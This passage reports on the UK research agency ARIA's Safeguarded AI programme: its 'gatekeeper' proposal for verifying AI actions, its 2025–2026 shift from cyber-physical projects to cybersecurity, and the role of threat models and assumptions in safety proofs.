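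### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body. Dalrymple was its first director. According to Ammann, who has since succeeded him, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could work in business and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This would then help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that blocks any AI action it cannot verify as safe.

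In November 2025, the agency dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reported his view that full guarantees of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the realistic course is to work on controlling and limiting the harm.

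The agency then cancelled a planned second round of projects in cyber-physical settings, where software controls physical equipment. The first-round projects are continuing to their scheduled end. In one, on the supply of medicines, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain. According to ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the speed of AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

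In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann now considers early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The plan puts cybersecurity first and focuses on open-source tools that many AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Power grids, transport and medical devices remain possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

The agency is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It also accepts further proposals for awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with the next deadline on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A separate team will attack each finished system.

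The agency's stated reasons are the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It does not say that the models failed, and none of this shows that modelling the physical world is impossible. But without the second round of cyber-physical projects, there will be less evidence about whether the proposal works outside software.

Moving to software doesn't remove the need for an outside model. ARIA asks its teams for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", where a threat model lists what an attacker can do. Suppose a team proves that a firewall never passes a message without a valid key, and its threat model assumes that attackers have no keys. An attacker who steals a key gets through, even though the proof is still correct. Ammann expects that as AI agents do more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions.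 The programme aims she lists include tools for this, such as ones that search for hidden assumptions and ones that compare the model with what happens in operation.
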